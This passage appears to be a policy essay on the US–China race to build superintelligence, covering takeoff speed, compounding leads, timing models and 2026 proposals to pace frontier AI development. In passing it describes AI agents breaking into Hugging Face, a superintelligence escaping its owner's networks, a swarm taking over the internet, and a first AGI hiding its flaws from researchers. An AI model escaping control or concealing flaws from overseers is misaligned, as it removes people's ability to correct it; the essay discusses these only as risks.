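Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if the other does too, but would race if it expected the other to race. This supports the claim that mutual restraint is better than a mutual race, but it doesn't settle what a government should do when it cannot trust its rival.

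The problem appears in one of their own examples, in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If the leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it.

The answer changes if losing control would be much worse than Chinese dominance. If a Chinese project would also have a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control, American restraint would carry a 2 percent chance of that outcome and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. The United States should then hold back if losing control would be more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

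But suppose that China is certain to build superintelligence. If the United States holds back, the chance of losing control is still 10 percent, and the chance of Chinese dominance is 90 percent. If the United States builds first, the chance of losing control is also 10 percent, but China does not dominate. Building is then the better choice, however terrible a loss of control would be, unless the American effort makes that loss more likely. If racing raised the risk from 10 to 20 percent, holding back would be better only if losing control were more than nine times as bad as Chinese dominance. Someone who fears extinction might well think it is, but a government worried mainly about its rival might not.

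If a rival is determined to race, the case for restraint depends largely on how much racing against it adds to the danger. It could add a lot, because two competitors have more reason to cut corners than one developer working alone, and because a rival can steal what the leader discovers. But nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further and find that a state can do better by pausing even while its rival races, if it expects losing control to be harmful enough. But if the two sides are nearly level and expect less harm from losing control, fear of the rival can still force both to race.

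Advocates of racing answer, as Aschenbrenner did, that a long lead gives the leader time to be cautious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that his worry about racing and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race in which the United States and China were evenly matched. Anthropic argued in a 2026 statement on AI leadership that democracies must stay ahead so they can shape the rules.

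How well a unilateral pause works depends on how long safety work takes. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If six months of extra work is enough to make superintelligence safe, the United States could finish it before losing its lead. If the work takes decades, no plausible lead is long enough, and only an agreement could provide the time.

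Katzke and Futerman also argue that China would have the least reason to attack an American project if it thought it could still win the race. But in a race that close, the United States would have no time to spare for safety. A comfortable lead would provide that time, but would also give China more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues also cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War considered defeat worse than nuclear war.

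The case for restraint includes sharing alignment research, even with a rival that keeps racing, because no country benefits when another loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing has a drawback, because methods that make AI more reliable can also make it more useful to a competitor.

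### If there is no leap

The trap depends on a very rapid leap, and there are reasons to doubt one will happen. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that superior intelligence speeds up discovery most when there are many possible explanations and the evidence is noisy. When answers are easy to find, even random guessing works quite well, and intelligence makes the search only 1.8 times as fast in the paper's model. But in the physical world, testing many explanations usually takes many experiments, and each one takes time however clever the experimenter is.

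This objection is strongest for new weapons, materials and medicines. It is weaker for AI research and hacking, where AI agents can test many ideas on computers within minutes. A superintelligence might therefore escape its owner's networks long before it could equip an army. But if experiments and factories slow down everything else, a lead of a few months gives a much smaller advantage, and people have more time to correct their mistakes.

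## Slow, continuous progress: a manageable balance or a permanent arms race

If AI takes decades to go from human level to superintelligence, a country six months behind its rival has only slightly worse AI for six months. Some writers conclude that states can manage such a competition, as they have managed others. Critics expect an endless arms race, or fear that one country could still pull ahead, so gradually that no one could stop it.

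### Technologies that nobody won

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 came out, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the "races" for electricity, cars and computers barely changed the balance of power between countries. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. By contrast, when the United States developed stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only somewhat easier to detect.

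Alexander expected AI to be like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind would be using an older model and could steal the technology to catch up. He made an exception for a takeoff so fast that AI transforms itself overnight, but he thought there would be little point in getting there first because nobody would be able to control the result. He was mainly criticising people who say both that AI is too ordinary to need alignment and that it is too important to lose to China.

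His examples make the argument look a little stronger than it is. Countries that industrialised late were poor for much of the interval, and many were colonies. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence". The first was the gap in wealth that the Industrial Revolution opened between the countries that led it and the rest. The stealth bomber is an awkward example too. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft as one of the few fields in which a leader has stayed ahead for decades.

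They still expect AI to spread quickly. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines depend on factories, capital and skills that people learn on the job. AI methods spread through published papers, products that anyone can query and researchers who change employers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. Competitors learnt from the release alone that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

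Chinese laboratories also learn directly from American models. Anthropic has documented that three of them used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own models on the answers. Under these conditions, a leader's faster progress also speeds up its rivals.

Armed forces take longer to absorb a technology than companies do, which also makes sudden dominance less likely. *Engines of Power* (2021), by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues that electricity's military effects were broad but slow to arrive, and that many came indirectly, through gains in civilian productivity. Armies that could draw on a strong electrical industry benefited most. If AI follows the same course, how well a country spreads it through its economy will matter much more than being one model ahead. A country that adopted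 AI badly for thirty years would still end up weaker, regardless of who invented it.

### Failures that come early

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), makes the fullest case for treating AI this way. They worry less about who develops AI methods than about how people deploy them. Organisations try out a new system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, so most failures should appear while they can do little harm. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible robbed a shop, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well in these trials and badly afterwards, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard that as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also helps people detect deception.

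They also think governments know how to end a race to the bottom between companies. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment firms all neglected safety while other people bore the cost of accidents, and stopped when regulation made the firms pay. Similarly, Cruise deployed its self-driving cars more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media has gone less well, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

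They see little reason for countries to race, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. A government that lets its hospitals use unreliable AI harms its own patients. They therefore compare AI to nuclear power, which set off no arms race and was held back in many countries by a public backlash.

This comparison covers only part of the problem, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where an arms race between states is most likely. Their argument is also about accidents in use, but accidents during development may affect people outside the lab, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the break-in partly supports their argument, because it happened while the agents were still too weak to do lasting damage, which is the kind of warning that gradual progress is supposed to produce.

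Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded more about the technology but little about how fast society will absorb it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and say institutions need serious reform. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They have founded a research organisation to study, among other things, whether AI can recursively improve itself. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient through normal policymaking instead of emergency measures.

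In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". The economy has so far behaved much as they predicted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. But those figures reflect how businesses use AI, and would look the same even if capabilities were rising quickly inside laboratories.

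### A race without a finishing line

Arbel and Tokson point out that military AI has no endpoint like the American Moon landing that ended the space race, since each side can always add more capability. They take this as a reason not to race. If no lead lasts, they argue, governments should weigh the benefits of being ahead against the drawbacks, as they do with any other industry.

The lack of an end to the race also supports a gloomier conclusion. If no lead lasts, no leader can feel safe, and each side has a reason to keep racing for as long as the other does. The pressure to cut corners, which would be intense but short in a fast takeoff, could last for a generation in a slow one.

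Small steps make it harder to stop. Suppose each new generation of AI carried a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe, and developers released two generations a year. A government that feared falling behind might reasonably accept that risk each time, but over twenty years the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33 percent. Anyone who wanted to stop would have to explain why the next generation was unacceptable when the previous one, which was almost the same, had been accepted.

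The same thing can happen with human control. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. When one side's weapons react faster, the other has a reason to remove people from one more decision. Arbel and Tokson also quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who said that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment". His argument does not depend on any date or takeoff speed, so an official could repeat it every year.

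Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a scenario in which neither the United States nor China can gain a decisive advantage. Both make steady progress and neither dares to strike first, so they compete through proxy wars and displays of force, any of which could escalate. He adds that AI could be able to destabilise civilisation without reliably giving either side victory, so the lack of a winner would not guarantee safety.

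Rivals who meet repeatedly can also learn to cooperate, as a later section on game theory explains. The Cold War provides evidence of both tendencies.

### What the Cold War cost

The nuclear arms race ran for more than forty years, from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the START treaty of 1991, which cut the superpowers' long-range arsenals. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues estimated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that the United States alone spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996.

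The arms race was dangerous as well as expensive. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and that false alarms from early-warning systems repeatedly brought the world close to nuclear war. Neither country had a decisive advantage for most of this period, and much of the danger came from keeping large forces on alert year after year. The world's survival is weak evidence that such a standoff is safe, because nobody would be here to assess it if it had gone wrong.

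Arms control limited the rivalry without ending it. Alexander observes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that START and its successor, New START, held for a few decades before breaking down over tensions about Ukraine in 2023 and expiring in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An AI agreement would have to hold as long as the START treaties did to outlast a thirty-year takeoff.

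Slow progress would make an agreement easier to keep in one respect. Aschenbrenner doubted that an AI treaty would hold because he thought a lead of months could be decisive. If a lead that short cannot be decisive, a small violation matters less, and the other side has time to detect it and respond.

In other respects AI is harder to limit than missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. Inspectors could count the chips, but if algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a given ability would need about 59,000 times less computation after ten years. A slow takeoff gives diplomats more time to write a treaty, but a limit on chips would become less effective as algorithms improved over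 that time.

Governments would also have less incentive to limit AI than to limit nuclear weapons. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, and no company makes money by using them. Better AI would keep bringing profits as well as military power, so a government that limited it would face opposition from its own businesses even when its generals were satisfied with the military's capabilities.

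### How a gradual lead can compound

Rivalry may not last forever, because small differences in growth can eventually leave one country dominant. Alexander gives an example in his introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a joint US–Chinese slowdown. Suppose AI lets the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. Each year the American economy becomes 2.5 times as large and the Chinese one twice as large, so the ratio rises by a factor of 1.25. If the two economies start out equal, the gap grows as follows:

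| After | Growing 100% a year | Growing 150% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times its starting size | 2.5 times | 1.25 |
| 3 years | 8 times | 15.6 times | 1.95 |
| 5 years | 32 times | 98 times | 3.1 |
| 10 years | 1,024 times | 9,537 times | 9.3 |

No sudden change occurs in any of these years, yet China, despite becoming a thousand times richer, ends up with an economy about a ninth as large as America's. At today's growth rates, this gap would take far longer to open. A country growing at 5 percent a year would need about 77 years to build the same lead over one growing at 2 percent.

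Alexander thinks the larger country "could easily crush its rival", but that is less certain than the arithmetic. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents, and China also has nuclear weapons. In *AI 2040*, the two governments prevent the gap from opening. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, countries in the scenario limit their growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power.

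The example also assumes that the two growth rates stay different for ten years. If China caught up with the American rate after three years, the ratio would stop growing at about two. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Davidson, explains why the gap between the rates might widen. Once AI can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so a larger economy grows faster. Davidson models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback.

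In this formula, output becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀), so an economy that starts twice as large gets there in half the time. No real economy would reach infinite output, but the formula shows how the gap widens before that point. When 40 percent of the smaller economy's time to infinite output has passed, the larger economy is six times its size, up from twice its size at the start. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

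Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade together and outgrow it. It would first need to produce more than half of world output to outgrow them on its own. Davidson thinks it could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

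Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there. An American AI system might, for example, show German workers how to build robots in a German factory, and the robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips.

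The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower over 20 years to test how often a lead of this kind fades or grows. In the model, better AI makes wide deployment easier, and wide deployment produces experience that improves the AI. Rivals also copy the leader, and its advantages decay. When hardware is plentiful, the gap widens by itself if the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two decay rates. For example, if leads in technology and deployment each fade at 0.2 a year, a feedback product above 0.04 is enough. When hardware is scarce, a richer leader can still pull away by buying more of it.

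In about half of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Only 4 percent of those simulations lacked the self-reinforcing AI progress that drives an intelligence explosion. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions, because AI progress was already self-reinforcing in more than 60 percent of the range that Sytsma sampled for it. About 1,500 simulations should have fallen outside that part of the range, and 82 of them, or roughly one in 18, reached the hundredfold gap. The simulations do not give real-world probabilities, and they leave out alliances and loss of control, but they show that a runaway lead does not require an intelligence explosion.

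A gradual lead is also easier to stop. Sytsma simulated followers who waited until the leader was five times richer and then restricted the leader's access to advanced computing and other supplies. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in about 6 percent of cases with one. However, the follower would need to control something the leader could not do without, and the leader would probably see the restrictions as an attack.

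### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a "soft" takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. During that revolution, he thought, a country 30 years ahead could have conquered the world, since the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the pace, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Britain never got 30 years ahead because its inventions leaked out of a whole economy over decades, but a company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

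In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew his central argument for why a soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 10 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If research then becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 100 ideas a year and needs less than four months to find those 30.

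If progress becomes ten times faster, the leader can stay three years ahead only if it also adds secret ideas ten times as fast. That would happen if each side used only its own discoveries, just as two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart while they accelerate. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rival gets them too, and the lead in time becomes much shorter. Kokotajlo judged that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

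Kokotajlo did not rule out a decisive advantage. He thought that doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain one. Automated research makes this easier to imagine, because a laboratory whose own AI makes most of its discoveries would depend less on what others publish. Christiano, whose view of takeoff Kokotajlo was answering, agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could.

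Christiano's doubt was about money. A company that keeps its technology to itself earns less than competitors that sell theirs, so it buys fewer chips and falls behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors might support such a company for several years, or that a government could pay for a secret project out of taxes on a booming economy. A project like that would also close many of the leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe, since rivals could not query an unreleased model.

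Spies might steal secrets, but a rival needs time to use them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. If progress were ten times faster, a five-month delay would matter about as much as those four years did.

### What makes balance or endless rivalry more likely

A lasting balance first requires that technology spread faster than the leader can pull away. This is more likely if laboratories keep selling access to their best models and most new ideas come from shared research. Export controls on chips make it less likely, as do China's proposed limits on exporting frontier models. Governments that use these restrictions to prolong a lead therefore also make slow progress less likely to end in a balance.

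But the spread of technology only keeps the two sides close together, which doesn't rule out an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union were close for much of the Cold War. How safely two rivals could live with such a balance would depend on what they competed over. In commercial AI, regulators can often trace accidents and make companies pay for them, so Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to expect safety to improve. In military AI, secrecy hides many failures, and the people who suffer from them may live in another country. A long rivalry over weapons will probably be endless unless each government can check roughly what the other is building and both expect to gain from a limit. They probably have the best chance of agreeing on one while they are nearly level, because a country that is pulling ahead may see no need for a cap on growth, even if its rival sees one as its only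 protection.

All of this assumes that progress leaves institutions time to respond. Christiano did as much as anyone to make the case for a gradual takeoff, but *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he warned on a podcast in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year. If they do, slow adoption of AI in hospitals and factories would not help much, because the gap between rivals would open inside the laboratories first.

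## The case for moving quickly now and slowing down near the end

If the gap between rivals opens inside the laboratories, the last few months before superintelligence could matter more than all the years before them. Some people therefore treat when AGI should arrive and how to handle those final months as separate questions. They would move quickly now and slow down only near the end.

### OpenAI's argument in 2023

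Altman wrote in 2023 that many people at OpenAI considered a short timeline with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant", and he gave his reasons in a single sentence. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post by two outsiders who did not fully accept the argument, reconstructs it step by step.

The argument for moving quickly now and slowing down later starts from the claim that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one, partly because researchers can use each generation of AI to help align the next. That is likely to work only if the next generation is not much more capable than the current one.

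The less obvious claim is that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes soon. One reason is the compute overhang Altman mentioned. After a five-year ban on large training runs, for example, a developer could use five years of new chips at once and skip several generations of AI that researchers would otherwise study one at a time.

The other reason for moving quickly is competition. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier laboratories, all of them Western, and most admitted that AI was risky, so they had some chance of agreeing to slow down together. If they waited, they would face more competitors, some of them Chinese, with more money at stake.

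The argument also depends on time during takeoff being worth more than time before it. Safety researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, regulators respond to things they have seen, and the public gets practice at living with AI. A reader commenting on the post roughly estimated the tradeoff. If algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress, a pause in AI research stops only half of it, so a six-month pause adds six months now and takes away three later. That is a net gain unless the later months are worth more than twice as much. Nobody has measured this ratio, but another commenter guessed that the later months are worth ten times as much for alignment research, in which case the pause would lose five times what it gained.

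OpenAI's leaders argued for speed, but in 2023 Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Without a later slowdown like this, their argument is hard to tell apart from the case for racing.

One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over when AGI arrives. If takeoff will be fast anyway, hurrying only makes it happen sooner.

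### What happened to the overhang

Developers moved quickly after 2023, so we can ask whether the overhang shrank. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold per quarter grows tenfold in two and a half years. A ban on large training runs that did not restrict chip production would therefore create an overhang quickly, although chip factories might expand more slowly if their biggest customers could not train new models.

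But AI companies paid for much of this growth. A company that hurries also buys more chips, which gives chip factories a reason to expand. The February 2024 post *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* made a similar complaint about OpenAI.

Spending more can also speed up takeoff directly, according to *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. In this model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. A developer who reaches that level by spending more does so with less efficient hardware and software, so the AI has more easy improvements left to find. Software matters most, because AI can improve it without waiting for new factories.

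A bigger training run also provides more automated researchers, since the computers that trained an AI can then run many copies of it. In the model, a hundredfold increase in spending allows ten times as many copies. The copies partly duplicate one another's work, so research goes only about three times as fast.

If developers use up the available investment three times as fast before takeoff, the model's peak speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the extra researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. These speeds are absurdly high, and the model's author calls them illustrative, chose several inputs arbitrarily and spent 33 hours on the whole post. The effect also disappears if timelines are long enough for investment to reach its maximum before takeoff. Still, the model shows that the overhang argument can count against hurrying as well as against a pause, because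 pausing software research and spending heavily on training both leave more software improvements for the AI to make later.

A commenter replied that the model underestimates the benefits of spending early. The commenter argued that the key variable is the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run. Because the number of chips keeps growing, raising that share early leaves less time for an overhang to build up.

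Developers do not seem to have used up the overhang this way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. If other laboratories are similar, most new chips have gone to running models and experiments, and a developer could still redirect them to one enormous training run. Three years of moving quickly would then have brought AGI closer without removing the overhang, which was the reason for moving quickly in the first place.

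### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) sums up the mixed position as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by curing ageing. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

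Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and p₀ the chance that launching today would kill everyone. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, let r = −ln(1 − g). The best time to launch, in years from now, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

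or immediately, if the result is negative.

If the risk is 50 percent today and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in the model is 9.4 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 19 percent, but at the model's death rate about 21 percent of people now alive would have died. About 64 percent could expect to reach the long life, compared with 50 percent if the launch were immediate. If safety work removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting would gain so little that it would be better to launch at once.

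The model counts only the interests of people alive today, which Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective. But extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if those generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile, provided it makes extinction less likely. Counting future generations therefore favors a longer wait than the formula gives. Many people would also refuse a 19 percent chance of killing everyone, whatever the reward. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

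Bostrom's slogan comes from a more detailed model in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, at 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50 percent, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. The best pause once AGI arrives lasts 1.3 years and reduces the risk from about 30 percent to about 15. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause lasts only 3.6 months. If the decision-maker could also speed up development in the 50 percent case, it would be best to pause and then launch 11 months before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

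The case for hurrying depends on a burst of safety progress after AGI, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. The burst might not happen if the first AGI hides its flaws from the people studying it, or if developers spend the months after its arrival building its successor.

### What a six-month lead buys

A developer that is far enough ahead can pause after reaching AGI, even without a law or treaty. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up and so is unlikely to become a permanent ban.

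Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If it stops completely, its rival catches up in six months. If it continues at half speed, the rival takes a year to catch up, but the leader spends half of that year's effort on moving forward. Either way, the leader gains six months of extra safety work. If the rival doubles its own speed, by stealing research or by automating it, a complete stop gains the leader only three months.

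The table uses Bostrom's assumptions to estimate how much that time could reduce the risk of catastrophe. It starts from a 20 percent risk when AGI arrives and shows the risk that remains after the leader has spent its whole lead on safety.

| Lead spent on safety | Risk left if safety work speeds up as Bostrom assumes | Risk left if it stays at 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 16.4% | 19.7% |
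| 6 months | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 years | 9.7% | 16.2% |

At best, a six-month lead removes about a third of the risk. If AGI does not speed up safety research, the leader gives up its whole advantage to reduce the risk by only one percentage point.

Six months is also roughly how far Scher and colleagues thought the United States was ahead of the nearest Chinese company. Individual laboratories have smaller leads. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is "very substantial", because American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A laboratory that paused for six months would probably be overtaken by another American company before any Chinese one caught up, so the United States can use its national lead for safety only if its laboratories slow down together.

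### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several groups asked for that kind of coordination in 2026. In July, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to help build the necessary tools. In September, the lawmakers behind AI safety laws in three states wrote to the companies, in a letter posted on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). According to a California State Senate press release, they wanted an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up.

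Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the 2023 argument about the value of time during takeoff, but Amodei now thinks the valuable time has begun. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet.

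He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but no single company's lead is nearly that long. His plan would put outside evaluators inside each company, have companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away. Some of the coordination between companies could run into legal problems, so it would need government support.

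In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he argues for slowing down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, let the government block risky training, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

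A 90-day wait would limit the feedback loop to at most four cycles a year, and a 60-day wait to six. Either wait would slow progress less than a full pause of the same length, because older models could keep helping. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, working without any AI for 90 days would delay progress by about 45 days, and working without just the newest model would delay it less. The delay would grow as AI did more of the research, which is also when the wait would matter most.

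OpenAI's proposal, also from November, would limit how capable AI becomes instead of how fast it improves itself. Altman and Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their 2023 idea would have allowed a fixed amount of growth each year, regardless of progress in safety research.

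A limit on capability requires a way to measure capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower score. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks. A model could then become much better at hacking or research while its perplexity stayed within the limit. Perplexity might work as one measure among several, but a treaty that relied on it alone could miss large gains in capability.

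David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect established companies from competition (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Others have questioned Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was already winning when Amodei called for a slower race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Scientific American observed that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public.

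Audits and embedded evaluators could indeed burden a small company more than Anthropic. The charge applies less to the waiting period, because the wait affects whoever has just trained the most capable model and gives competitors time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points, though he is otherwise critical of Anthropic.

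### Whether anyone would stop

The mixed position works only if the leading companies slow down when the time comes. According to Amodei, that time has come, so the companies' behaviour in 2026 is an early test of whether they will.

Anthropic put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems. These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race. But it will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the short wait partly to pressure from investors. That would allow 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, so it hardly restricts a company that needs months to train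 a model. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

Competitors were still speeding up. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Scientific American had earlier quoted a sceptic as saying that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but a company gives up nothing by approving of a slowdown until it has to delay a model.

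Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz thinks this strategy adds to the problem, because staying in the lead also means racing to superintelligence, and competitors copy that too. Even a company worried about self-improvement gains a great deal from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

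Bostrom also considers the opposite failure, in which leaders pause and never resume because each year they might decide to delay the launch again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one developer or an international body controlled the timing. With several companies within a few months of each other, the more likely mistake is to pause too briefly or not at all.

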